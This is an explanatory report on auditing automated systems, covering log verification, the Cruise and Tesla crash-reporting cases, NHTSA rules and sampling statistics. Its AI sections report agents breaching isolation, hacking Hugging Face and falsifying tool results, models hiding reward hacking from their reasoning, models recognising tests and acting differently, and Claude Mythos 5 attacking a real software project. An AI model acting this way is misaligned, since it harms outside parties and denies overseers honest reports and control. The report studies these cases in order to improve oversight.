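A check that flags nothing might be too lenient. To test this, the researchers compared 199 clean logs with the ledger from a different task, and the reverse check flagged every one. They later extended the comparison to the two remaining log formats without changing the rules. It detected 52 of 56 alterations and again flagged no clean log. After the researchers fixed one weakness, the comparison also worked fairly well against a model that knew the rules and tried to defeat it.

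Routing a message through the separate program took only about a millisecond. The ledger needs to hold little more data than the log, but the researchers' version took 2.78 times as much space because it kept repeated copies of files that two harnesses rewrite at every step.

### Where the second record falls short

An operator who controls both the log and the ledger can falsify both, and only a copy held by someone else can expose this. The company that supplies the model may have one. Dai and colleagues retrieved its copies of all 708 model calls behind the 84 later runs, and each matched the ledger exactly. For the two formats they added afterwards, the company returned copies of only about three-quarters of the calls. This safeguard also disappears when an AI company runs an agent on its own model, since the operator and the supplier are then the same.

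The ledger can also miss the final output of a run. It normally captures a command's output when the harness passes it back to the model, but the last output is never passed back. The monitor on the machine records only whether the command succeeded. The one rewrite that the comparison missed in the later set changed "failed" to "passed" in a run's final output. If an email agent's last step is to send a message, the ledger would contain the command but might lack the mail server's reply. Without that reply, an auditor could not use the ledger to check a rule about reporting failed emails.

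Every task in the study lasted at most seven minutes and involved code on one machine. Agents that work for days or act through many outside services would create longer records and more routes that a monitor could miss.

Vehicles need a different second record because streets have no gateway. Austin's school bus cameras are independent of the fleet but record only illegal passes. If each bus also logged the time and place of every stop with its lights flashing, an auditor could compare that list with the fleet's log. If a bus stopped near a robotaxi and the fleet's log had no entry for the stop, that would suggest the car had failed to detect the bus. An entry in the fleet's log with no matching stop could come from a false detection or a bus from another district.

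### Preventing gaps and estimating them

An operator can avoid some gaps in a log by making the system save a record before it acts. Shaw tested a service that normally saves each decision before it answers, and returns an error if it can't. In 70 runs with 155,946 requests, Shaw subjected the service to crashes, network failures, full disks and other faults. Every decision that reached a client was recorded in the chain.

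This design produces the opposite error. The chain recorded 287 decisions that never reached the client and 4,548 that arrived after the client had stopped waiting, so an auditor who counted every recorded permission as an action would count too many. The service was also limited to about 58 decisions a second for one customer on the laptop used in the test.

The protection also depends on a setting. An agent configured to "fail closed" does not act if it gets no decision. By default, the product lets the action run and marks it as having run without a decision. An auditor should ask for the setting and its history. The service has no record of any action that bypasses it.

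The overlap between several incomplete records can suggest how much they all missed. Researchers use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate animal populations and other groups that nobody can count directly. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) applied it to agents, using the running logs as one record and what the actions left behind, such as changed files and sent messages, as the other.

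Suppose the logs list 80 actions, the end state shows 60, and 48 appear in both. The auditor has seen 92 different actions. The end state shows 48 of the 80 logged actions, or 60%. If it also shows 60% of the actions that the logs missed, then the 12 that appear only in the end state are 60% of 20. The logs missed 20 actions, and 8 of those appear nowhere:

unseen actions = (only in end state × only in logs) / in both = (12 × 32) / 48 = 8

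Theodoro repeatedly stopped and restarted the software that delivered the logs, so that about 7% of actions disappeared from every record. The method's 95% range contained the true number in 269 of 277 runs. Another 23 runs had technical faults. Counting them as failures gives 269 of 300, too few to show that the method met the study's target of 90%. A range calculated from two running logs, without the end state, contained the true number in only 10 of the 277 runs because the same outages hit both logs.

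The estimate can also fail without any warning. In a simulation where the logs lost slightly more of the actions that the end state could not show, the estimated range contained the true number only 19% of the time, yet it was almost as narrow as before. The same problem arises if thick fog hides a school bus's lights from both a car and a street camera. The two records will agree well on the encounters they did capture, and the estimate of what they missed will be too low.

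No one in the live test was trying to hide anything, so the results provide little evidence about an operator that deletes selected entries. The method estimates how many actions are missing, but not whether they broke a rule. Eight unseen emails could all have had approval, so the claim about them remains undecidable.

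## How far can the operator's or the system's own account be trusted?

Most audits begin with somebody's account of what happened. An operator files a crash report or tells a court what data it holds, and an AI agent may explain its actions when asked. An outsider can sometimes check the account against another record, but often only much later.

### Cruise's first report

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car ran over her and stopped. It did not detect that she was underneath, so it tried to pull over and dragged her more than 20 feet (6 metres), according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California (*Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*).

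NHTSA's rules at the time required a report within a day, with a description of events before, during and after the crash. Cruise's description left out the dragging. Its next report, ten days after the crash, did not correct the omission.

Cruise's description left out the behavior that an auditor would need to check against a conditional rule. The draft GTR's rule about staying put after a collision did not apply to Cruise in 2023, but an auditor who applied it to that description would have passed the car, because Cruise described the car as hitting the pedestrian and stopping.

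The morning after the crash, Cruise employees tried to play the video for NHTSA in a video call, but technical problems kept the part with the dragging from playing, and nobody described the dragging aloud. That afternoon the company filed the incomplete report, and on the same day it gave NHTSA a copy of the video. Within a day of the crash, the agency therefore had a written account and a recording that contradicted it, both from Cruise.

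### What Cruise's lawyers concluded

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October and accused the company of not disclosing the dragging. The next day Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review its dealings with regulators. The firm examined more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current or former employees and contractors for a report that Cruise (2024) filed with the California Public Utilities Commission.

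The lawyers found that more than 100 Cruise employees, including some who later briefed officials, had been told about the dragging before the briefings on 3 October. They concluded that Cruise had meant to disclose the dragging by playing the full video and letting the "video speak for itself", but that in three meetings a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing it properly. They also described the company's leaders as fixated on correcting news reports that blamed the Cruise car, not the Nissan, for the first collision.

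A review that a company pays for can still produce damaging facts. The lawyers Cruise hired established how many employees knew, which an outsider could not easily have done. Their finding about intent is weaker, because they did not interview the regulators and could not determine conclusively which video Cruise had shown the DMV.

Smith's *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* adds that the law firm's clients included GM, yet its report contains nothing about GM's internal discussions. The firm's report does mention that Cruise told NHTSA about the dragging in its 30-day report "at the urging of GM". Smith also criticises the heavy redactions in the attached engineering analysis. He considers Cruise's treatment of the press the worst part of the affair, because the company chose not to update a public statement that omitted the dragging.

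In November 2024, Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record "with the intent to impede, obstruct, or influence" its investigation. That is hard to reconcile with the lawyers' finding that the company had meant to disclose everything. Under a deferred prosecution agreement, in which prosecutors hold back a charge as long as the company meets conditions, Cruise had to pay a $500,000 fine, set up a safety compliance programme and report on it annually for three years. It had also agreed to pay a civil penalty of $1.5 million to NHTSA and $112,500 to the utilities commission.

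Losing its permit probably harmed Cruise more than any of these fines. After the suspension and a recall, the company laid off nearly a quarter of its employees.

### Tesla's missing snapshot

Cruise described an event incompletely, but Tesla was wrong about whether it had the data. On 25 April 2019, a Tesla Model S drove through a junction in Key Largo, Florida, at about 62 mph and hit a parked vehicle and the couple standing beside it. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injured Dillon Angulo. The driver, George McGee, had switched on Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, and was reaching for a dropped phone.

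Within about three minutes of the crash, the car packed its sensor video, crash-recorder data and other records into one file, uploaded the file to Tesla and deleted its own copy, according to Electrek (2025). Tesla calls such a file a collision snapshot. In the lawsuit that followed, Tesla told the plaintiffs that it did not have the file.

Thadani and Siddiqui, in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*, describe how the plaintiffs proved that Tesla had received the data. Two months after the crash, a police investigator took two of the car's computers to a Tesla service centre, where a technician told him the data was corrupted. The police kept the computers, and the plaintiffs obtained them in 2024. A hacker known as greentheonly then searched a forensic copy of the Autopilot computer's contents. Within minutes he found key data marked for deletion and confirmation that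 Tesla's servers had received the car's data snapshot.

Alan Moore, a forensic engineer who testified for the plaintiffs, told the court that Tesla had all of this data within minutes of the crash. Tesla later acknowledged that the data had been on its servers. But a software engineer and manager on the Autopilot team testified that someone at Tesla had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" the central copy. The two statements are hard to reconcile.

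Tesla's lawyer called the company "clumsy" but denied that it had hidden anything. He told jurors that Tesla had no reason to hide the snapshot, because it showed that an attentive driver would have had time to react. The plaintiffs used the same data to argue that the car should have warned McGee. The car had detected a vehicle about 170 feet ahead and a pedestrian about 116 feet ahead. At 62 mph, a car covers those distances in 1.9 and 1.3 seconds.

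The plaintiffs asked for penalties over the missing data (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions*). According to Thadani and Siddiqui, Judge Beth Bloom did not find "sufficient evidence" that Tesla's failure to produce the data was intentional, but she ordered the company to repay what the plaintiffs had spent retrieving it.

Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* gives a harsher account, saying the trial judge found in October 2025 that Tesla had acted wilfully. But the October 2025 order quoted by CleanTechnica (2025) concerns testing documents and applies the procedural rules of Florida's state courts. The Key Largo trial was in federal court, so the order appears to come from a different case.

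Whether an operator hides a record or can't find it makes little difference to an audit, because the auditor lacks the record either way. An auditor who is told that data doesn't exist should ask for evidence, such as upload receipts and deletion logs. In this case the upload receipt was on the car's computer, and Tesla could not easily change it once the police had the computer. Greentheonly says he could not extract the data from a similar crash today because Tesla has tightened access.

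### Where the Tesla case stands

In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible. It ordered Tesla to pay $42.6 million as its share of the compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, about $243 million in total. Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, according to Insurance Journal (2026).

Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. In July 2026 the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to overturn the verdict or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, which would leave Tesla owing about $170 million. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending. The Chamber, a business lobby, also filed a brief against the verdict.

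### What operators must report in the United States

NHTSA has ordered about 106 companies to report crashes. The current version of the order, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect in June 2025 and replaced the one-day deadline that applied to Cruise. A company must now report the most serious crashes within five calendar days of learning about them, and less serious ones by the 15th of the following month. The order applies if the automated system was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until the crash ended.

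The table applies the order to some invented events involving a robotaxi.

| Event | Report |
|---|---|
| It knocks over a cyclist, who is unhurt apart from a torn jacket | Within five days |
| It hits a wall and a truck tows it away | Within five days |
| It scrapes a parked car and causes $300 of damage | Monthly |
| Another car bumps it while it is stationary and causes $300 of damage | None |
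| It passes a flashing school bus, and an oncoming car swerves into a lamp post and causes $5,000 of damage | Monthly |
| It passes a flashing school bus and nobody hits anything | None |

The last row follows from the order's definition of a crash, which requires physical impact and actual or alleged damage, injury or death. The robotaxi in the row above touched nothing, but the order also covers crashes that a vehicle contributes to, or allegedly does.

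In its May 2026 notice *Agency Information Collection Activities*, NHTSA responded to comments on extending the order. It declined to require reports of near misses because they would add to companies' work. It also plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation, which will give the public another chance to comment.

A company whose vehicle breaks a traffic law without crashing may still have to tell NHTSA about the cause, because federal law separately requires manufacturers to report safety defects. But this duty applies only once the manufacturer decides that a pattern of breaches amounts to a defect, which can be long after the first breach. NHTSA can also demand answers to specific questions from any company, as it did with Waymo over the school buses, but it first needs a reason to ask.

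### What the public may not see

Companies may ask NHTSA to keep three parts of a report confidential: the name of the automation version, whether the vehicle was operating within the conditions its maker designed it for, and the narrative. NHTSA sees the full report and publishes the other parts, except for personal information.

Those exceptions are few but important for conditional rules. If a rule requires a car to hand over or stop once it leaves its designed conditions, the second field records whether the rule was triggered. A reader would look in the narrative for what the car did next. In Cruise's case, a public version without the narrative would have hidden both the description and the fact that it left something out.

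Some commenters in 2026 wanted the reports to be independently verified. NHTSA rejected this as unnecessary for now, arguing that it would delay reports the agency wants while the evidence is fresh. It checks police reports, news stories and consumer complaints for crashes that companies failed to report, and investigates further where it sees a need. This is a reasonable division of labour for crashes, which tend to leave damage and witnesses, but it works less well for breaches that leave neither.

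### Britain and California

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle can qualify as self-driving only if it can travel legally as well as safely. The Act defines "legally" in terms of the risk that the vehicle will commit a traffic infraction, so a breach counts against the vehicle even if it doesn't cause a crash. The regulator can demand information from the responsible companies and require people to attend interviews. Giving false safety information or withholding it can be a crime, with heavier penalties if someone dies or is seriously injured. Many of the detailed duties depend on regulations made under the Act.

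Since July 2026, a California law known as AB 1777 has allowed police officers to issue a notice of noncompliance to a company when they see its driverless car break a traffic law. The company must report the notice to the DMV. This covers a car that illegally passes a school bus without hitting anyone, but only if an officer notices. The DMV can also suspend a company's permit, which puts more pressure on the company to answer the agency's questions than most fines would.

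None of these systems has operators report every time a rule was triggered. Even if a company honestly reported all its breaches, the regulator couldn't calculate a breach rate unless it separately asked how many times the rules were triggered.

### OpenAI's invited investigators

Outsiders had fewer established powers over AI companies when OpenAI's agents broke into the Hugging Face platform in July 2026. OpenAI invited METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI-safety organisation, to investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their findings and the conditions they worked under.

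| | What the investigators had | What they depended on OpenAI for |
|---|---|---|
| Period | Mostly 7–13 July | OpenAI chose the dates |
| Agents' messages | More than 70,000 messages and files | OpenAI collected and supplied the data |
| Transcripts | About 1,300, with the agents' raw reasoning | OpenAI searched for and selected them |
| Questions to staff | Conversations with nine researchers | OpenAI made them available |
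| Main model involved | No access | OpenAI had deactivated it |
| Publication | Their own report | OpenAI could remove any non-public information beyond the basic terms of the work |

This is much more access than most outsiders get. A regulator that receives only a company's summary cannot read the reasoning an agent produced before each action. The investigators also took no payment, although OpenAI gave them free use of its models, a benefit they valued at roughly $400,000.

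The first set of transcripts was a poor sample because OpenAI had picked its roughly 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. When the investigators pointed out that their data was incomplete, the company invited them back and supplied 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simpler search for any agent that had used the main message board. The planned two-day visit became six days over three visits. The investigators write that they significantly expanded and revised their report as a result.

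They then tested the new set for gaps by picking 100 messages at random from the board and searching the transcripts for the action that posted each one. From this they estimated that the agents in the set were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, and that the transcripts contained a little over 90% of it. Some transcripts were missing small parts or ended early.

The same comparison of two records exposes an incomplete log. Here both records came from OpenAI, so the test was better at finding accidental gaps than deliberate ones. The investigators noticed no sign that OpenAI had removed anything from the transcripts, and the company attested that it had not.

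### What they found, and what they could not examine

The investigators found that roughly 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another had communicated, and that about 700 had taken part in the attack. The agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the test would score them. In a shorter post with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) adds that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

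More than 7% of the transcripts in the set contained tool results that an agent had deliberately falsified. All the cases the investigators found were small and easy to spot. They saw no successful changes to a transcript after the event, but could not rule them out.

The investigators did not examine how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, because these questions were outside the agreement. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI's 37-page report covered the incident from before the attack to the days after it. The investigators did not see that report before publication or check its claims.

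OpenAI's report was still valuable because it covered matters that the outsiders could not. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company found evidence that its training may have inadvertently reinforced some of the behaviour. This admission is unflattering, which makes it more believable than a reassurance would be, but nobody outside the company has tested whether it is complete.

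Even an unpaid investigator has a reason to soften criticism of a company if they need to be invited back. Wijk and colleagues knew that their report might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders in future. They say this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions.

A legal demand removes that pressure. Axios reports that Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August 2026. The company can contest a subpoena in court, but it doesn't choose the questions. But a prosecutor's office may lack people who can interpret a thousand long transcripts, so the two approaches work better together.

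### Does a model's stated reasoning match what it did?

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and an auditor can also ask a model afterwards whether it followed a rule. Either account would be convenient evidence if it were reliable.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic gave models the same multiple-choice questions twice, once without a hint and once with a hint that pointed to a particular answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably influenced it, so the researchers checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of such cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

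A second experiment is closer to an audit. The researchers trained models on tasks where a flaw in the scoring rewarded wrong answers. The models learned to exploit the flaw in more than 99% of cases, but in most of the task environments they mentioned it in their reasoning less than 2% of the time. In those environments, an auditor who searched the reasoning for an admission would rarely have found one.

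Those models are old by late 2026, and the hints were simple enough for a model to use without writing anything down. Harder tasks may require models to write out more of their reasoning. For example, the OpenAI agents often wrote that they were acting outside their assigned tasks, and the investigators could hardly have reconstructed their motives without these passages.

If an agent writes "I have no approval for this, but I will send it anyway", the auditor has good reason to look for a breach, but the absence of such a statement is very weak evidence that the agent followed the rule.

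### Asking the model afterwards

A model may give a more useful account if its developer trains it to. OpenAI tried this in *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025). After its normal answer, a version of GPT-5 wrote a separate report that listed the instructions it was supposed to follow and whether it had followed each one. Training rewarded this report only for honesty. Admitting a breach did not lower the reward for the main answer, so hiding one brought no extra reward.

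On tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke an instruction and failed to admit it in 4.4% of cases on average. That is a share of all cases, including those in which the model behaved well. The model would have concealed or overlooked about one breach in nine if it had broken its instructions in 40% of cases, but almost half if it had broken them in only 10%. An auditor therefore needs the share of breaches that the model admitted, just as judging how a fleet behaves around school buses takes more than its violations per trip.

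A model can also be honest but wrong. Suppose Rosa approves an invoice and an agent mistakenly attaches an older version. The agent may sincerely say it had approval. Training for honesty does not help with a mistake the model never noticed, but comparing the attachment's fingerprint with that of the approved invoice would reveal it.

Models' accounts of other models need similar care. The transcripts in the Hugging Face case were too long for people to read, so Wijk and colleagues delegated much of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran the same model. In one write-up, the analysis agent failed to make clear that an agent's code submission was malicious and had a misleading description. A second analysis agent, asked to review the behaviour, suggested that the first might have made it sound too worrying.

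The investigators found no specific evidence that either had lied. However, they found that Sol often took the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and they warn that their report may be too charitable in places. Using a model from another developer might reduce this problem, though models from different companies can share blind spots.

### When a self-report is worth having

Operators hold the best data, which gives their self-reports a large advantage. Waymo's engineers, for example, could trace school-bus violations to a software release, and Cruise had the full video within hours. A regulator that ignored operators' accounts would lose most explanations of why a system broke a rule.

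Penalties for getting it wrong make an operator's own account credible. Under NHTSA's order, an untruthful or late report can bring a civil penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, capped at about $139 million for a related series of violations. If every day counted, a false report left uncorrected for a year could cost roughly $10 million, or 20 times Cruise's criminal fine.

The size of the penalty matters less if nobody is likely to discover the falsehood. In the simplest model, an operator that cares only about money will report a breach truthfully if

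p × F > G

where p is the chance of discovery, F is the penalty for a false report, and G is what the operator would gain by hiding the breach. If hiding it is worth $1 million and the chance of discovery is 5%, the penalty has to exceed $20 million. If cameras on school buses raise the chance to 50%, a penalty of just over $2 million is enough. Independent records therefore make operators' own reports more reliable, including reports of events that the cameras missed, as long as the operator can't tell which events those were.

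G also depends on how regulators treat honest operators. If a company would lose its permit for admitting a breach, it has much to gain by hiding it. Prosecutors gave Cruise credit for publishing its internal investigation and for volunteering facts they would not otherwise have obtained. Such credit encourages cooperation, but Cruise cooperated only after learning that the government had opened an investigation. An operator that comes forward earlier should get better terms.

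A penalty also needs a statement that somebody can prove false. Cruise's report was plainly incomplete because the form asked what happened after the crash. If the form had asked only for "a summary of the incident", the company could have argued that its summary was fair. An operator that reports on school buses should therefore have to state how many stopped buses its vehicles met, how many they passed, which software each vehicle was running, and which records it searched.

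## How many cases must be checked, and can tests stand in for the field?

When an operator reports every stopped school bus its vehicles met, an auditor can check some of those encounters. If the auditor finds no breach, the value of that result depends on how many encounters the auditor checked and how they were chosen.

### Miles and runs are the wrong denominator

NHTSA used Waymo's mileage to infer that the Atlanta incident was probably not the first of its kind. Mileage was good enough for that inference, but it can't give a breach rate, because most miles don't involve a school bus with its lights flashing. The hypothetical fleet described earlier met only 12 such buses in 10,000 trips, so almost all of its trips are irrelevant to the breach rate.

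A large set of agent runs may include few that test the rule. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts for cases in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to outsiders' real systems. The search found four incidents, all of them already known. Only 9.2 million transcripts (about 2%) showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses. The others probably gave the model no chance to break into anything, so a rate of four in 481 million probably understates how often it did so when it could.

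Anthropic's first search covered roughly 141,000 transcripts in which the company believed Claude could have reached the internet. It missed some such transcripts, including the one that contained the fourth incident. An auditor who lists triggers wrongly can therefore miss breaches as well as miscalculate the rate.

In a separate request, NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each vehicle had crossed a school zone. That count is the right kind of denominator for a rule that applies only in school zones.

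### The rule of three

Let p be the chance that a system breaks a rule in one encounter with its trigger. If the encounters are independent and p stays the same, the chance of n encounters without a breach is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record that long would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

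p ≈ 3/n

The last column of this table shows how many trips the invented fleet would need to meet that many flashing buses.

| Encounters, all clean | Upper bound on the breach rate | Trips needed |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 25,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 250,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 2.5 million |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 | 25 million |

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this formula to surgeons, some of whom claimed that their operations had no complications. A surgeon who has done 30 operations without complications could still have a complication rate of nearly 10%.

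A large robotaxi fleet could reach 30,000 encounters. At 3,000 a week, which fits Waymo's figure of thousands, this would take ten weeks. But Waymo's figure may include buses with their lights off, and somebody would have to check every encounter.

The bound is an upper limit on the breach rate, not an estimate of it. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that a 95% bound chosen out of caution can backfire when someone uses it in later calculations. For example, a regulator that applied the 1% bound to the next 30,000 encounters would predict 300 breaches from a fleet that had never had one.

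The true breach rate also remains uncertain when an audit finds only a few breaches. The hypothetical fleet drove past 3 of the 12 buses it met with flashing lights, or 25%, but that result is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 5% to 57%.

The formula also assumes that the auditor notices every breach. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers who see a drug reported as having no side effects to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them, how many patients they studied, and for how long. If a checker catches 90% of breaches, the bound becomes 3/(0.9 × n), which is 1.1% for 300 encounters with no detected breach. If it catches half, the bound is 2%.

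Nobody knows what share of breaches end in a police citation, so an absence of citations gives no such bound. Similarly, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug regulators' guidance advises companies not to calculate a side effect's frequency from the rate at which doctors and patients voluntarily report it.

### When the encounters are not independent

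Suppose all 300 clean encounters took place at ten bus stops that the cars pass every morning. If a car always behaves the same way at a given stop, the auditor has only ten cases, and the upper bound is 26% instead of 1%.

A software update can change p. Waymo's school-bus fix also included other enhancements, according to the recall report published by NHTSA. If an auditor has 270 clean encounters from before such an update and 30 from after, only the 30 count toward the bound for the new version, which is about 10%. An agent's operator can change the model, the instructions or the tools overnight. A thousand copies of one agent may also all misread the same instruction.

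Random selection solves part of this problem. If the auditor draws 300 encounters at random from a complete list for March and finds no violations, the 1% bound holds for that list even if many of the encounters happened at the same stops, but it does not extend to April.

### False alarms when breaches are rare

Checking thousands of cases by hand is slow, so an auditor may use a program or a language model to flag likely breaches. Suppose a checker catches 90% of breaches and wrongly flags 5% of clean cases. The auditor runs it on 100,000 emails, of which 0.1% break the approval rule.

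| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| No breach | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |
| Total | 5,085 | 94,915 | 100,000 |

Only 90 of the 5,085 flags, or 1.8%, are correct. If 10% of the emails broke the rule, 67% of the same checker's flags would be correct. To judge how far to trust a flag, an auditor therefore needs to know roughly how common breaches are, as well as how accurate the checker is. The 5% false-alarm rate is not pessimistic, since the language-model readers discussed earlier had an allowance of 10%.

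An auditor who reported the share of flagged emails as the breach rate would give 5.1%, about 50 times the true figure. A formula can correct this if the error rates are known:

breach rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

Here it gives (0.05085 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05), or 0.1%, which is correct. But if the auditor believed the false-alarm rate was 4.9% instead of 5%, the estimate would more than double, to 0.22%. When breaches are this rare, the auditor can't rely on error rates measured on a different set of emails.

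### Correcting the count by hand

A better method is to check a random sample from each column of the table. Suppose the auditor reads 1,000 of the flagged emails and finds 18 breaches. That rate, 1.8%, suggests about 92 breaches among all 5,085 flagged emails, give or take about 40.

The auditor also has to read some of the emails the checker passed. Suppose a random 3,000 of them contain no breach. By the rule of three, up to 0.1% of the 94,915 unflagged emails, or about 95, could still be breaches. The auditor then has a reasonable estimate of how many breaches the checker caught, but the checker could have missed anywhere from none to about as many as it caught.

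Human reviewers make mistakes too. In *Reliability of the Peer-Review Process for Adverse Event Rating*, 30 reviewers judged whether medical cases involved an adverse event. By the study's estimate, the average reviewer recognised 65% of the real events and correctly cleared 82% of the other cases, and the worst recognised under 6% of the real events. A reviewer who wrongly flagged 18% of clean emails would be no use for measuring a breach rate of 0.1%. Matching an email to a grant is much easier than judging a medical record, but several people should read each case when a rule depends on meaning.

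The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested its automated monitor for AI cheating on examples that people had already found. It treats the monitor's results as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some cases. People may have found the most obvious examples first. If so, the monitor would miss more of the others than the test suggests.

A small set of known cases is a weak test of a search method. Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts found all four known incidents, but a method that catches only half of such incidents would find all four about 6% of the time.

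### Encounters that neither record caught

The sampling methods above need a list of triggers, and the list may be incomplete. An auditor with two records can estimate the gap by the capture-recapture method described earlier for agents' actions. Suppose a fleet's logs contain 200 encounters with flashing school buses, the buses' own logs contain 180, and 150 appear in both. If the two records are independent, the estimated total is

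200 × 180 / 150 = 240

The auditor has seen 230 different encounters, so both records missed about 10.

Almost the same counts could come from 300 encounters. In this invented example, rain makes both records worse:

| | True encounters | In fleet logs | In bus logs | In both | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear weather | 200 | 180 | 160 | 144 | 200 |
| Heavy rain | 100 | 20 | 20 | 4 | 100 |
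| All together | 300 | 200 | 180 | 148 | 243 |

The combined calculation is 57 encounters too low because rain hides the same buses from both records. Separate estimates for each kind of weather give the right total, but only if the auditor knows that weather is the cause. In practice, an estimate based on four encounters found in both records is also very uncertain.

The estimate will instead be too high if the fleet's logs are best downtown and the buses' logs are best in the suburbs, because few encounters will appear in both. Mismatched clocks also raise the estimate. If they cause the auditor to miss 10 of the 150 matches, it rises from 240 to 257.

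A car that fails to recognise a bus is likely to drive past it without logging the encounter, so the breach rate may well be higher among unlogged encounters than among logged ones.

### Can staged tests supply the missing cases?

A tester who parks a school bus with its lights flashing can create 30 encounters in a day and 300 in two weeks. The hypothetical fleet would need 250,000 trips to have 300 encounters. But the resulting 1% bound applies only to encounters like the staged ones, and only if the system behaves the same way when nobody is testing it.

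Volkswagen's diesel cars behaved differently in the laboratory than on the road, in effect following a conditional rule triggered by the test itself. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused the company of installing software that detected the official laboratory test from signals such as the car's speed and steering wheel position. The software ran the emissions controls fully during the test and cut them back on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

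Repeating the laboratory test would never have exposed the discrepancy, because the cars would have passed every time. Researchers found it by fitting portable instruments to cars and driving them on ordinary roads.

### AI models that recognise a test

Volkswagen's engineers had to write that software, but an AI model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it to. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. The models' AUC scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, against 0.5 for guessing. Among each company's models, the newest did best.

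A model that can recognise a test when asked may not act differently because of it. *SayDo (2026)*, a benchmark of models that control robots, found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of hazardous tasks when its reasoning suggested that it suspected a test, and in 39% of the others. The suspicion may not have caused the difference, because an obvious hazard might both make a task look more like a test and make the model less willing to do it. In one task, the model wrote that refusing might be correct, guessed that the test probably required it to pour a liquid anyway, and poured it.

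Experiments that directly edit a model's reasoning also give conflicting results. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness (2026)* cites one in which adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often a model acted covertly. In another it cites, the same kind of edit had little or no effect on the answers of open-weight models. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models (2026)* reports that one outside evaluator declined to assess a model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested.

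### Replay with one fact changed

Replay starts from a real encounter. The tester restores the system to a point just before the decision, then runs it forward once with the trigger and once without it, keeping everything else the same. For the email rule, the tester might return an agent to the moment before it sends an invoice and change only the recipient, from a supplier to a colleague inside the firm.

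| External recipient (trigger on) | Internal recipient (trigger off) | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Gets approval | Sends at once | The agent responds to the trigger. |
| Gets approval | Gets approval | The agent obeys, but may ask before every email. |
| Sends at once | Sends at once | The agent ignores the rule or doesn't notice the trigger. |
| Sends at once | Gets approval | The agent has the rule backwards. |

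A run with the trigger off doesn't test the rule by itself, but comparing it with an otherwise identical run with the trigger on helps show what caused the response. Field records rarely allow this comparison, because two real encounters almost never differ in only one respect. Language models' responses also vary from run to run, so the tester has to repeat each version many times.

Replay is harder for vehicles. To switch off a bus's lights in recorded video, the tester has to edit the images, and the car's software may react to the editing. Once the car departs from what it did in the original drive, the rest of the recording no longer matches what the car is doing, so a simulator has to generate what happens next.

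### The UK institute's investigation

UK AISI used replay to investigate an incident in one of its security tests. In July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the exercise. The model described the people it targeted as simulated. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in nine of its 43 runs.

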